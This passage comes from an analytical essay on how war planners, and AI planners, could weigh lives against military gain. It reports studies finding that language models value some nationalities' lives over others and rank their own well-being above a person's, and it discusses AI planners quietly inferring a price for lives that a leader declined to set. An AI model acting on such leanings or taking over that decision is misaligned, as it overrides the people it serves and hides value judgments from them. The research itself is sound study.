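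Even where a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues describe a neural network that had to work with at least half of its parameters set to zero. The engineers trained it seven times before they found a weight that brought it close enough to this requirement. They could instead have used a method that raises the weight during training while the network falls short of the requirement and lowers it when the network exceeds it.

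Ramirez and colleagues are also concerned about accountability. Anyone can check whether a system has met a stated limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible change. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. They give the example of a language model that should never produce unsafe responses but produces a few because this makes it slightly more helpful, without anyone having had to approve the trade.

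They accept that a weight may be better for a preference that isn't absolute, and concern for casualties is usually partly absolute and partly not. An inquiry could easily check a limit of 25 deaths, whereas few ministers could say what a λ of 0.8 would lead to. But a planner that has only a limit gives no weight to deaths below it. If the staff added a plan with 67 points and 12 deaths, the planner would still pick D, which scores one point more but causes 13 more deaths. The leader could avoid this by keeping the limit and adding a weight for deaths below it, though somebody would then have to choose that weight.

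### Separate limits for separate operations

Suppose the four-plan operation takes place in the north with its limit of 25 deaths, while another operation in the south has a limit of 40. The staff in the south have three plans. The first gains 38 points with 15 expected deaths, the second gains 48 points with 35, and the third gains 50 points with 40. Within these limits, the planner picks plan D in the north and the third plan in the south, for a total of 118 points and 65 expected deaths.

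B in the north and the 38-point plan in the south would give the same 118 points with far fewer deaths, 45 in total. The separate limits rule this out because B causes 30 deaths.

The two limits have very different shadow prices. Allowing five more deaths in the north adds 2.4 points per death, while reducing deaths in the south from 40 to 15 loses about half a point per death avoided. When the shadow prices differ this much, moving some of the allowance to the operation with the higher one can save lives, gain points, or both. A planner with a λ of 0.6 for both operations would have chosen the combination with 45 deaths.

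In practice, armies have paid different prices to save different soldiers' lives. American divisions in the Second World War paid several times more per life to protect tank crews than they would have paid to protect infantry. The army's more recent switch to better-armoured vehicles saved infantry lives fairly cheaply, but Rohlfs and Sullivan found that the same vehicles didn't reduce deaths at all in administrative and support units. An army with too few of them for everyone would therefore have saved more lives by giving them to the infantry first.

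The combination with fewer deaths may not be better if the two groups aren't interchangeable. Suppose the northern deaths are residents of a town and the southern ones are the attacker's soldiers. That combination then spares 25 soldiers by killing five more residents, who never agreed to take part in the war. Many people would refuse that exchange, and a leader who thinks one resident's death should count as much as five soldiers' deaths might accept roughly the limits the planner already has.

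A leader who holds that view can defend the higher total. But two committees working separately could have set the same limits by accident, or set limits that favour soldiers over residents by the same ratio. The leader can only find out which group the limits favour by comparing the two shadow prices, and separate limits help people avoid that comparison. The higher total is much harder to justify if all the dead would be soldiers from the same army.

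### Absolute priority for lives

A leader could try to avoid prices by giving lives absolute priority. As with the infinite weight at the port, the planner would compare deaths first and consider gain only to break a tie. The philosopher James Griffin called this "trumping", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

Under absolute priority, the planner chooses A from the four plans. If the staff then add a plan with five points of gain and 9.999 expected deaths, the planner must choose it over A, giving up 55 points of gain to lower expected deaths by 0.001. Casualty estimates are almost never exactly equal, so gain would hardly ever affect the choice.

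Absolute priority breaks Continuity, one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory, the usual mathematical account of rational choice under risk. When someone ranks three outcomes from best to worst, Continuity requires them to accept a gamble between the best and the worst over the certainty of the middle one, if the chance of the worst is small enough. Suppose the best outcome is 90 points with no deaths, the middle one is 60 points with no deaths, and the worst is 60 points with one death. With absolute priority, the planner takes the certain 60 points even if the chance of a death is one in a billion. No finite λ gives this result at every probability.

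One way to soften the rule is to ignore small differences in expected deaths. Suppose the planner treats two plans as tied when they differ by fewer than five expected deaths, and then chooses the one with more gain. Plans A, B and C have gains of 60, 65 and 70 points and 10, 14 and 18 expected deaths. The planner ranks B above A and C above B, because each pair differs by only four deaths. But it ranks A above C, because they differ by eight. No plan is best, so the planner's recommendation would depend on the order in which it compared them.

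Griffin also described a weaker priority, in which, once there is enough of one value, another outranks any further amount of it. A leader might say that 80 points is enough and that after that only lives count. The planner would then choose B over C, which is sensible. But the problem with tiny risks comes back once a plan has 80 points, because a reduction of a thousandth of a death would outweigh any further gain in points.

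### Whether a leader must be able to rank every pair

So far the leader has always been able to say which of two plans is better, or that they are equally good. Expected utility theory requires this for every pair of options, an axiom called Completeness. Some philosophers and economists think a perfectly reasonable person could violate it.

Suppose the leader doesn't think A is better than B, or B better than A. That could mean they are equally good, in which case one extra point for A should decide the matter. If the leader still can't choose when A has 61 points, the plans weren't equal, and the leader has what philosophers call a preferential gap. Joseph Raz used a similar case, in which someone chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

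1. Plan A is neither better nor worse than plan B.
2. Plan A with 61 points is better than plan A with 60.
3. Plan A with 61 points is not better than plan B.
4. So plan A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good.

The conclusion follows because, if A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. The second premise is hard to deny. Some critics reject the first premise and say that one plan is better but the leader doesn't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is a vague word, like "bald", so it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. A leader could reply to the first group that the difficulty remains even if the staff know every consequence of both plans. Broome is harder to answer, because a vague comparison may feel the same to the leader as a gap.

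Ruth Chang accepts the argument but denies that the options must therefore be incomparable. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* she distinguishes incomparability from parity, which she treats as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates her argument with a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and one small step along the line shouldn't make a comparison impossible. So he must be comparable with Michelangelo too, although neither is more creative and they aren't exactly equal. Chang thinks the leader can be justified in choosing either A or B if they are on a par, but that no choice between them can be objectively rational if they are incomparable.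 For a choice to be justified, the economist Amartya Sen requires only that no other option is better.

Economists have shown that utility theory doesn't need Completeness. Aumann did so in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), though in 1964 he published a correction because one of the theorems was false as stated and needed stronger assumptions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later represented incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions instead of one. In the four-plan example, the set could contain one function for each weight λ from 0.6 to 2, and the leader would prefer one plan to another only if it scored higher at every weight. Such a leader prefers both A and B to C and D, but has no preference between A and B.

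### The argument from exploitation

The main argument for Completeness is that people with gaps in their preferences can be led into pointless losses. Suppose the leader has approved plan A, which has 60 points, and can't rank it against B, even if either plan gets a point or two worse. The staff suggest B, and the leader agrees to switch. They then suggest a version of A with 59 points, and the leader agrees again. The leader has given up a point for nothing.

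This isn't decisive, because the leader could have stayed with B at the second step. Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore constructs a longer sequence. Applied to the plans, it has four steps, and the leader knows them all beforehand:

1. Approve A with 59 points, or wait.
2. Approve A with 58 points, or wait.
3. Approve B with 80 points, or wait.
4. Approve B with 79 points, or keep A with 60.

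The leader reasons backwards from the last step, where either choice would be reasonable. At the third step, waiting could lead to the worse version of B and can't lead to anything the leader prefers to B, so the leader would approve B. The second step is then a choice between B and A with 58 points, and again the leader could reasonably choose either. So at the first step, waiting could lead to A with 58 points and can't lead to anything the leader prefers to A with 59. The leader therefore approves A with 59 points, although the leader could have kept A with 60 by waiting at every step.

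Gustafsson needs several premises to conclude that the gap itself is irrational. One is that rational people who know what choices are coming don't pay for something they could have kept for free. Another is that each choice should depend only on the options still open, since a rejected plan can no longer be carried out. A third is that if a series of choices is irrational, at least one of the choices is too, unless the fault lies in the person's beliefs or preferences. Gustafsson also assumes that whether a choice is rational now can't depend on what the person actually does later, and that if a gap survives when one option gets slightly worse, it also survives when the other does.

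*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the premise about sunk costs. It proposes a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option already turned down. A leader who follows this policy can safely wait at the first step. The policy then rules out A with 58 points, and if the leader later turns down B, it also rules out the 79-point version. The leader ends up with A or B at full value and never has to act against a preference. Remembering the rejected options prevents the loss in this case, though Gustafsson would say that the leader is letting options that no longer exist influence the decision. A planner that logs every rejected plan could follow the policy easily.

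The post is about advanced AI systems. Some people expect these systems to develop complete preferences because they would avoid losses of this kind, but the post concludes that this argument gives little reason to expect complete preferences. War also differs from Gustafsson's sequence because leaders seldom know which plans the staff will offer next month, so a leader who loses a point may just have been badly informed.

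*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) argues against gaps without relying on a series of trades. It imagines two people and two kinds of life, as an artist or as a banker, that nobody can rank. In the first lottery, a coin toss decides which person becomes the artist and which the banker. In the second, both become slightly better-off artists if the coin lands heads, and both become bankers if it lands tails. The second lottery gives each person better prospects, so it seems better overall. But neither of its outcomes is better than either outcome of the first, which suggests that the second lottery can't be better. Without gaps, these two lines of reasoning wouldn't conflict.

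Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural reply for someone who believes in gaps is to accept that a lottery can be better even if none of its outcomes is better. This is odd, but perhaps no odder than telling a leader who has struggled to choose between A and B that one more point should settle the choice.

The disagreement affects what the staff can learn from a leader's choices. Suppose the same four plans come up in March and in April, and a leader with a gap approves B the first time and A the second. Staff who assume complete preferences would infer from the first choice that λ is at most 1 and from the second that it is at least 1, and conclude that it is exactly 1. They would then expect one extra point to decide the next case, but the leader might still be unable to choose.

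## Filling in the missing weight from past decisions or from a model's own leanings

Staff who want to learn a price for lives from past decisions have to allow for leaders contradicting themselves. In March, a leader may refuse to pay $30 million to spare a life because of a bad night's sleep or a confusing map, then pay $40 million to spare one in May. Economists' standard method is to assume that people usually choose what they value most but sometimes make mistakes, and then to find the price that makes the whole record most likely.

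### Fitting a price to a record

Suppose the port staff find six earlier operations in which the leader could pay extra for a plan with ten fewer expected deaths. The figures are invented:

| Extra cost per life spared | Leader's decision |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Paid |
| $20 million | Paid |
| $30 million | Refused |
| $40 million | Paid |
| $50 million | Refused |
| $60 million | Refused |

No single price fits all six. Refusing at $30 million means that *w* is at most $30 million, and paying at $40 million means that it is at least $40 million. The staff therefore list what the leader chose and turned down each time, and assume that the leader was more likely to choose a plan the smaller its total loss, meaning its cost plus *w* times its expected deaths. The usual formula is called the logit:

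probability of choosing a plan = e^(−β × its total loss) ÷ the sum of e^(−β × total loss) over all the plans on offer

The number β measures how reliably the leader picks the plan with the smallest loss. When β is zero, the leader chooses at random, and as β grows, the leader makes fewer mistakes. The staff try many pairs of values for *w* and β. For each pair, they work out the probability of each of the six decisions in the table and multiply the probabilities. The pair with the largest product is their estimate.

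Here the best estimate of *w* is $35 million, which favours the slow port plan at $30 million per life. But $25 million explains the six decisions more than half as well, and it favours the fast plan. The staff would need a much longer record to be confident of either. Entering $35 million into the formula as though it were certain can hide this uncertainty. The formula then gives a probability of more than 99 percent that the leader will choose the slow plan, because it assumes that people make fewer mistakes when the stakes are high.

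### A charge for making the trade

The port formula counts a death the same whether or not anybody saves money by it. Many people don't, as the experiments on taboo trade-offs found. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, added a term to the logit model to capture this. In the terms of the port formula, it would be:

total loss = cost + *w* × expected deaths + *k*, if the plan accepts more deaths in return for a saving

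The penalty *k* is the same however many people die in the trade. It applies only when lives are given up to save money, since people don't object to spending money to save lives.

To estimate the penalty, the researchers asked 99 Dutch car commuters to support or oppose 16 versions of a national transport scheme. Each version raised or lowered car tax by €300 a year, the daily commute by 20 minutes, serious injuries by 100 a year and deaths by five a year. Nine of the 16 combined lower tax or a shorter commute with more deaths or injuries. The penalty for these was 0.44 on the model's scale of support, compared with 0.57 for 20 extra minutes of travel a day.

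Adding the penalty to the model also lowered the researchers' estimate of what a commuter would pay to prevent one death a year, from about €48 a year to about €39. Part of the higher figure therefore reflected dislike of the trade-off rather than concern for the victims. Neither figure is a sensible guide to policy. Multiplying either by several million car owners gives hundreds of millions of euros per life, so the commuters probably weren't thinking about the national total.

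The evidence for the penalty was weak. The penalty passed a one-sided significance test but narrowly failed a two-sided one, and adding it reduced the model's average prediction error only from 3.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The researchers also couldn't get reliable separate estimates for each kind of trade, such as deaths against tax or injuries against time.

*Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* (Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2025) found a much bigger effect in a larger study. In it, 708 Dutch people chose between health insurance policies that differed in monthly premiums and in how many patients would die for lack of cover. Under the ordinary logit model, people would pay €1.98 a month to save 1,000 lives. When the model included penalties for taboo trades, the figure fell to €0.57. People would also pay about €20 a month to avoid a policy that cut premiums and let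 more patients die. An analyst who ignored the taboo would have overstated the price of a life by a factor of about 3.5.

But in a second experiment, on paying to restore damaged donor organs, the average penalty among 691 people was close to zero. Only one group, about 16 percent of the sample, showed any sign of a penalty, and the evidence for it was weak. Smeele and colleagues suggest that transplants may feel so moral a subject that the taboo no longer stands out. They also set the penalty to zero in any group that seemed to like taboo trades, because their theory rules out such a preference, so we can't use their results to judge whether such people exist.

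If war leaders feel a similar penalty, staff could badly misread them. Suppose the port leader has a *w* of $20 million and a *k* of $1.5 billion. The fast plan has a total loss of $9.5 billion and the slow plan $9 billion, so the leader picks the slow plan. Staff unaware of the penalty conclude that the leader will pay at least $30 million per life. They then fit the landing craft with armour at $28 million per life, which the leader would consider a waste of money.

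The penalty also depends on which plan the leader starts from. Chorus and colleagues applied it to changes from the current situation, but in the port example there is no existing plan to change from. If the staff present the slow plan as the default, switching to the fast one saves money but loses lives, so it incurs the penalty. If the fast plan is the default, switching to the slow one spends money to save lives, so neither plan incurs the penalty and the fast plan comes out $1 billion ahead. The leader's choice could therefore depend on which plan the staff happened to make the default. Smeele's model avoids this by comparing the plans with each other, so the fast plan would incur the penalty whichever plan was the default.

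Whether a planner should copy the penalty is a separate question, because Chorus and colleagues meant their model to describe choices, not to recommend them. They doubt that citizens' discomfort should count when a government imposes a policy without consulting those citizens. In the port example, the leader spends $3 billion to spare people whose lives are worth $2 billion at the leader's own *w*. A leader who saw this written down might be relieved to have avoided the trade or embarrassed to have spent the extra $1 billion.

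### A written objective as partial evidence

Sometimes the record includes a written objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argued in *Inverse Reward Design* that an AI system shouldn't take such an objective literally, because people write objectives with particular situations in mind. In their example, a designer programs a robot to reach a target and prefer some kinds of ground to others, but never thinks about lava. The objective gives lava no weight, so a robot that followed it literally would walk into it. The formula in RAND's bomber study had the same fault, because it gave no weight to the aircrews.

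Their robot reasons backwards from the formula. It considers many objectives that the designer might really have had. For each one, it asks how well the written formula would have served that objective in the places the designer was thinking of:

probability of writing a formula, given the true objective ∝ e^(β × how well the formula's plans serve the true objective there)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot then uses Bayes' rule, the standard way of updating beliefs on evidence, to work out how likely each possible objective is to be the true one. The designer had pictured a place without lava, where the formula would have worked equally well whether the designer was indifferent to lava or terrified of it. The formula therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, so the cautious course is to walk around it.

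Suppose the port staff find a formula that the leader approved for supply convoys in an empty desert. It sets *w* at $10 million per soldier and doesn't mention civilians, so a literal reading gives civilians a weight of zero. Under Hadfield-Menell's approach, the formula is reasonable evidence of the weight the leader gives to soldiers on convoys, weaker evidence of the weight for soldiers attacking a port, and no evidence of the weight for civilians.

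Caution is harder for a war planner than for the robot because both plans for the port kill somebody. A plan that avoids any risk to civilians might get more soldiers killed. The approach also assumes that the designer was trying to state an objective and overlooked something. If a leader left *w* blank on purpose, a planner that fills it in as if correcting an oversight gets the leader's intent wrong.

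Companies have since made inferring preferences from people's choices a routine part of building language models. They ask people to rate or compare a model's answers, fit a score to those judgments, and train the model to produce answers that score well. *Inverse Reward Design* dealt with objectives that people had written carelessly. Ratings raise a different worry, that the people giving them may not have had a settled view. In a test described in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of requests that meant the same thing in different words. About one person in six changed their rating by more than 30 points between the two versions, and nearly one in four did so for a pair about a nuclear reactor. The paper concludes that people were making up their judgments on the spot from the wording. If leaders do this too, a price fitted to their decisions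 will partly reflect how their staff wrote the briefings.

### Where the record misleads

Even if a leader has a settled price for a life, past decisions may not reveal it. A purchase shows only the minimum the leader was willing to pay per life, as with the Air Force's escape capsule in Carlson's dissertation. Rejected alternatives would show a maximum, but an archive may hold only the approved order. The staff may also reject a plan before the leader sees it. If they discard one that costs $80 million per life because they assume the leader would refuse it, nobody learns whether they were right.

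An AI planner that chooses which options to show could make this worse. Suppose it estimates *w* at $20 million and shows only plans that cost between $15 million and $25 million per life. A leader who would pay $100 million picks the safest plan every time, so the planner can infer only that *w* is above $25 million. Sometimes including a plan that the leader would reject if the estimate were right could reveal more, but it takes up the leader's time and would look like a mistake.

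Pooling records from several agencies gives a longer but inconsistent record. Air forces, transport departments and army medical services have different budgets and answer to different people, so an average of their rates may be a price that no official ever accepted. Combining rates can also produce conclusions that officials would reject. Chorus and colleagues adapt a thought experiment by Harel and Porat about a government that will pay €2 million to save a life from flooding and will torture a suspected terrorist if this saves a life. A planner that combined these would conclude that the government should torture a suspect to prevent €2 million of property damage. Most governments would be horrified by that conclusion, although it follows from trade-offs they had accepted.

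A leader's rule against certain acts causes the most confusing errors in inferring a price per life from past decisions. Suppose the leader will never starve civilians or bomb a hospital. The slow port plan cuts off the town's food, so the leader picks the fast plan, which costs $3 billion less and kills 100 more people. To the staff, this looks like a price below $30 million per life. A month later, the leader refuses to bomb an ammunition depot beneath a hospital, which would be expected to kill two people, and spends $400 million on an alternative that kills nobody. Now the price looks like at least $200 million per life.

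The leader was consistent, but the logit formula cannot represent the rule. No price explains both choices, so the formula has to treat one of them as a mistake. Since it assumes that mistakes are rarer when the stakes are high, it would give more weight to the port decision, which a lower price always explains better. Unless the staff allow negative prices, the best-fitting price is therefore zero, which implies that a leader who refuses to bomb hospitals gives lives no weight. The staff could detect the rule by looking for cases where the act stayed the same but the number of deaths changed. A leader who refuses to bomb a hospital at 20 expected deaths, at two and at almost none is probably following a rule. Few governments face that choice often enough to leave such a record.

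### Whether inference overrides the refusal

A leader who refused to state a weight for lives might reasonably object if staff inferred one from past decisions. The leader took responsibility for each of 20 past operations separately and never agreed to a rule for the next. A divided cabinet could object even more strongly, because its ministers have no shared weight to infer.

The usual reply is that advisers have always guessed what their leaders would accept. After a few years, a good chief of staff knows which plans the leader will reject and leaves them out. Leaders value this skill and often choose advisers for it. A leader who forbade all guessing would have to read every plan the staff could think of, and with an AI planner that could mean hundreds.

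This is a good defence of guessing what the leader will want to see, but a less convincing one of writing down a price and applying it. A chief of staff can predict that the leader will hate a plan without putting a number on a life, and the leader can ask why a plan is missing or replace the chief of staff. But a planner's estimate of *w* could settle thousands of small choices, such as how much armour to fit or which road to take, before the leader sees anything.

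The leader still makes the decision if the planner uses its guess at the missing weight to pick five plans out of 300, tells the leader it did so, and produces the others on request. But if the planner uses the guess to recommend one plan, it comes close to answering the question that the leader declined to answer.

### What a language model prefers when nobody tells it

Suppose the staff have no useful record of past decisions, so they ask a language model which port plan is better. Whatever makes it favor one plan must come from its training or from how the staff asked.

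Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure such leanings in 23 models. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and made it choose the one it preferred. They repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then gave every outcome an average utility and a spread that together predicted the model's choices as closely as possible.

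The larger models' preferences were surprisingly consistent. Choosing at random would often produce cycles, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle.

To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes with different quantities, such as some number of lives in one country, and fitted a curve to the results:

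utility of *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

They set the curves for two countries equal to find how many lives in one were worth a given number in the other. On this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It ranked American lives below Chinese ones and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

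These rates are less reliable than they seem, partly because of the curve. If *a* is the same for both countries, the rate depends on the gap between their *b* values, divided by *a*. A gap of 2.3 gives a rate of ten to one when *a* is 1, and a gap of 0.23 gives the same rate when *a* is 0.1. A low *a* means that the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices, so a rate of ten to one could come from a strong preference between countries or from a slight preference combined with a low *a*.

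The curve would also be alarming in a war planner. It depends on the logarithm of the number of lives at stake, so every doubling has the same effect. If a model weighted deaths this way, going from one death to two would count for more than going from 200 to 300, which is the difference between the port plans.

Critics have also objected to the wording of the question, which described the options as observations about the world and asked which "implied state of the world" the model preferred. It's unclear whether the model should imagine saving these people or merely hearing about them. When critics reworded the question to be clearly about saving people from a fatal disease, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. Rates were also much closer to one life for one life when models could reason before answering. A serious planner would presumably reason first, so the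 ten-to-one figure is a poor forecast of what it would do.

### How much the leanings depend on the setting

If the rate at which a model trades money for human life changes with the setting, the staff can't test it once and rely on the result. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured models' preferences in several deployment contexts, including a school, a video blog and Reddit. The rate varied across contexts by a factor of 1.89 at the median. A model that valued a life at $22 million in one context could value it at nearly $42 million in another, and would recommend a different port plan in each.

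Preferences about human life and the model's own survival shifted most between settings. In the school setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video blog setting and for none in the other settings. The neutral wording that earlier researchers had used was the second most unusual setting, after Reddit. A military headquarters would be a new setting, so the staff would have to test a planner with the instructions and documents it will work from.

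Instructions can also change a model's weights. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a version of the logit formula to fit weights to models' answers in a test of politeness. The models had to choose what someone who tasted a bad cake would say to the person who baked it. The weights measure how much a model's answers favour being informative, being kind, and being seen to balance the two. Instructions to put information or kindness first moved the weights in the expected direction, but further than the same goals move people's weights. If the same holds for lives and money, an officer who tells an AI planner to "prioritise speed" may get a much larger change than intended.

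The same team tracked weights in smaller open models during the stage of training that uses people's or other models' judgments of answers. The weights changed most in the first quarter of that stage. The starting model and the text it had originally learned from seemed to matter more than the set of judgments used. A defence ministry that buys a commercial model and trains it further on its own doctrine might therefore keep much of the weighting the model had when purchased.

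*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that a model can answer two wordings differently without contradicting itself if they might reasonably mean different things. It therefore compares statements that differ only in a negation, where the correct relationship between the answers is known beforehand. The port staff could similarly ask the model whether the leader should approve the fast plan, and then whether the leader should not approve it. If the model agrees with both, the staff have very little reason to rely on its recommendation.

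Researchers disagree about how far these measured preferences influence what models do. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, and the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested seven models on tasks such as essays and translations, and attached to each task a consequence the model had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which consequence was attached found no reliable difference in quality, although the models could write better or worse in response to other cues.

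The two results are compatible. A model may not tend to work harder for outcomes it ranks highly, but still pick them when asked to choose. Ranking war plans is much closer to choosing a painting than to writing a better essay, so the second result shouldn't reassure the port staff much.

Asking a different company's model for a second opinion may not help either. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models became more capable, and suspect this is because the models learn from much of the same text. Three models could all recommend the fast plan because they share a leaning, and a leader might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

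The same researchers suggest replacing a model's leanings with values that people have chosen. They retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members had profiles drawn from American census data. This reduced the model's political bias, including on questions that weren't in the training. A government could hold a real assembly to decide how much a life is worth in war, but a leader who has refused to name a number may not want to accept the assembly's.

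### Who gets the kidney

Most of these experiments compare a model with itself. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices with people's when only one of two patients could receive a kidney. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and several versions of Gemini and DeepSeek. Newer models have since overtaken all of these.

When one transplant patient had the stronger claim on every count, more than 90 percent of people typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models made the same choice. When the considerations conflicted, most models often chose the patient most people rejected. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited. They often did not let a patient's children make up for a worse criminal record, although people were willing to.

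Some models followed a strict order of priority. People generally favoured a younger patient over one who drank less, but might choose the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health. A planner like this might rank plans by how long they would take and consider deaths only to break ties. The staff could easily miss this if they saw one recommendation at a time, because each would look reasonable.

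A planner is supposed to serve its principal, but these models departed from people's judgments most on the contested choices, where a principal is most likely to want a say. This matters even though the human majority may be wrong. Plenty of doctors, for example, would object to giving a kidney to someone because they drink less.

The models also showed less indecision than people did. In one set of cases, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, while no model went against its own usual answer much more than 6 percent of the time. When respondents could choose to toss a coin, people regularly did, but most models almost never did. Changing that option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. A cabinet evenly split over the port could get the same confident answer from such a model every time it asked.

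The researchers trained four open models on the decisions of 132 people, using 30 of the 40 cases each person had judged, and tested the models on the remaining ten. The best model's accuracy rose from 58 to 77 percent with training, about the same as that of a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. So a government with a long enough record of a leader's choices could probably train a model to match those choices more closely.

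The trained models also began to toss coins, but more than 60 percent of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had tossed a coin. A planner trained this way on the port leader's record might learn to pick the plans the leader would pick, but still recommend a plan in cases where the leader would have refused to choose.

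## Planning when the weight stays open

Instead of guessing the weight, a planner could leave it blank, do as much as it can without one, and go back to the leader only when the blank affects the result:

1. List the expected deaths in each group of people separately, and don't convert them to money.
2. Drop any plan that is worse than another on every count.
3. Score the remaining plans over a range of weights.
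4. Find the weights at which a different plan comes out best.
5. Ask the leader to choose between those plans.
6. Report how much gain each limit on deaths gives up.
7. If the leader doesn't answer, recommend a course that keeps other plans open.

This spares the leader from naming a price, but somebody still has to make several smaller judgments along the way.

### Counting the dead separately

Suppose the staff divide the expected deaths in the four northern plans between the attacker's soldiers and the residents of the town:

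| Plan | Gain | Soldiers | Residents | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 90 | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| D | 68 | 22 | 3 | 25 |

They then add a plan E, which gains 75 points and would probably kill 12 soldiers and 23 residents. B gains more and kills fewer soldiers and fewer residents, so the planner can drop E whatever a death is worth. But if all 35 deaths under E were soldiers, the planner would have to keep it, because a leader who thinks the army should bear the danger might prefer E to B. A planner that compared only total deaths would drop E in that case too. The planner should also keep a plan that loses by less than the error in the casualty estimates.

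Separating resident deaths from soldier deaths also changes the case for D. No single weight on total deaths makes D the best plan, but D scores highest if the leader subtracts one point for each resident killed and a fifth of a point for each soldier killed. D then scores 60.6, B 58, A 54 and C 36. A planner that had only the totals might have told this leader that choosing D was a mistake.

The table leaves out enemy soldiers, which gives them a weight of zero. Adding a column for them doesn't require anyone to decide what they are worth. But the planner can drop a plan only if it is worse than another on every count, and more columns make that less common. With ten groups, the planner might not be able to drop any plans, and the leader would be back to reading 300 of them.

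### Where the ranking changes

The planner now needs a range for λ, in points per death. The staff could get one by asking the leader about extreme cases. If the leader would not accept 200 deaths to gain 20 points, λ is above 0.1. If the leader would not give up 20 points to spare ten people, λ is below 2. Most leaders would find these questions easier than a direct request for λ, though one who objects to the comparison on principle may refuse them too.

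If the staff can narrow the range of weights to between 0.25 and 1, the planner needs no further input, because B is best or tied throughout that range. Two ministers could differ by a factor of four about what a death is worth and still get the same recommendation.

Over the wider range from 0.1 to 2, C or A can also come out best, so the planner asks the leader two questions. The first is whether ten more points would justify the deaths of ten more soldiers and 30 more residents. If not, the leader prefers B to C. The second is whether 20 more points would justify the deaths of five more soldiers and 15 more residents. If so, the leader prefers B to A. The staff should also say what the points stand for, such as a bridge or a week's head start, since nobody can judge whether ten unexplained points justify any deaths.

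The leader's answers imply that λ is between 0.25 and 1, so an economist would say that the questions are a disguised way to get a price. But the leader has only answered for this town and these soldiers. RAND's economists wanted to carry such answers over to the next design, and a planner that did so without permission would turn a decision about one town into a general rule.

The planner needs to treat limits with the same care. It could report the shadow price of the 25-death limit, 2.4 points per death, but that figure leaves out most of what would change if the leader raised the limit to 30. Moving from D to B would gain 12 points, spare 12 soldiers and kill 17 more residents.

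### The plan with the smallest regret

If the leader won't answer either question and the staff still have to recommend a plan, they could look for one that won't fall far short of the best plan, whatever the weight. A plan's regret at a given weight is how many points it scores below the best plan at that weight. At a weight of 0.1, the best plan is C with 83 points, and at 2 it is A with 40.

| Plan | Regret at λ = 0.1 | Regret at λ = 2 | Largest regret |
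|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| B | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| D | 17.5 | 22 | 22 |

The staff need to check each plan's regret only at the two ends of the range. Plotted against the weight, each plan's score is a straight line, and the best available score is a line that bends upwards wherever a new plan becomes the best. The gap between the two lines is the plan's regret, so it is always largest at one end of the range. Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest, a rule decision theorists call minimax regret, leads to B.

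The result depends on the range somebody chose, though it looks neutral because nobody chose a weight. If the staff start the range at 0.2 instead of 0.1, A's largest regret falls to 18 and the rule picks A. If they keep 0.1 and extend the top from 2 to 2.5, B's largest regret rises to 30 and the rule again picks A. With a range from 0 to 0.4, the rule picks C, the plan that kills 70 people. A staff officer who wanted a particular plan could get A, B or C by adjusting the range, and few readers of the summary would notice.

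The choice of unit also affects which plan has the smallest maximum regret. At a λ of 0.1, one point is worth ten deaths, so B's shortfall of six points is equivalent to 60 deaths. At a λ of 2, C's shortfall of 90 points is equivalent to 45 deaths. Measured in deaths, C therefore has the smallest maximum regret. The staff would need a reason for measuring regret in points other than that the software does so.

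Minimax regret is therefore best used to break a deadlock after the leader has approved the range. If the staff choose the range themselves, they answer much of the question the leader declined to answer.

### Copying a trusted decision-maker

A planner could also try to decide as a trusted person would. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, has been testing this idea in a programme called In the Moment. Developers usually test an AI system against right answers, but experts often disagree about the hardest choices in war, so there are no agreed answers to test against. DARPA (2022) therefore proposed measuring how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of trusted people.

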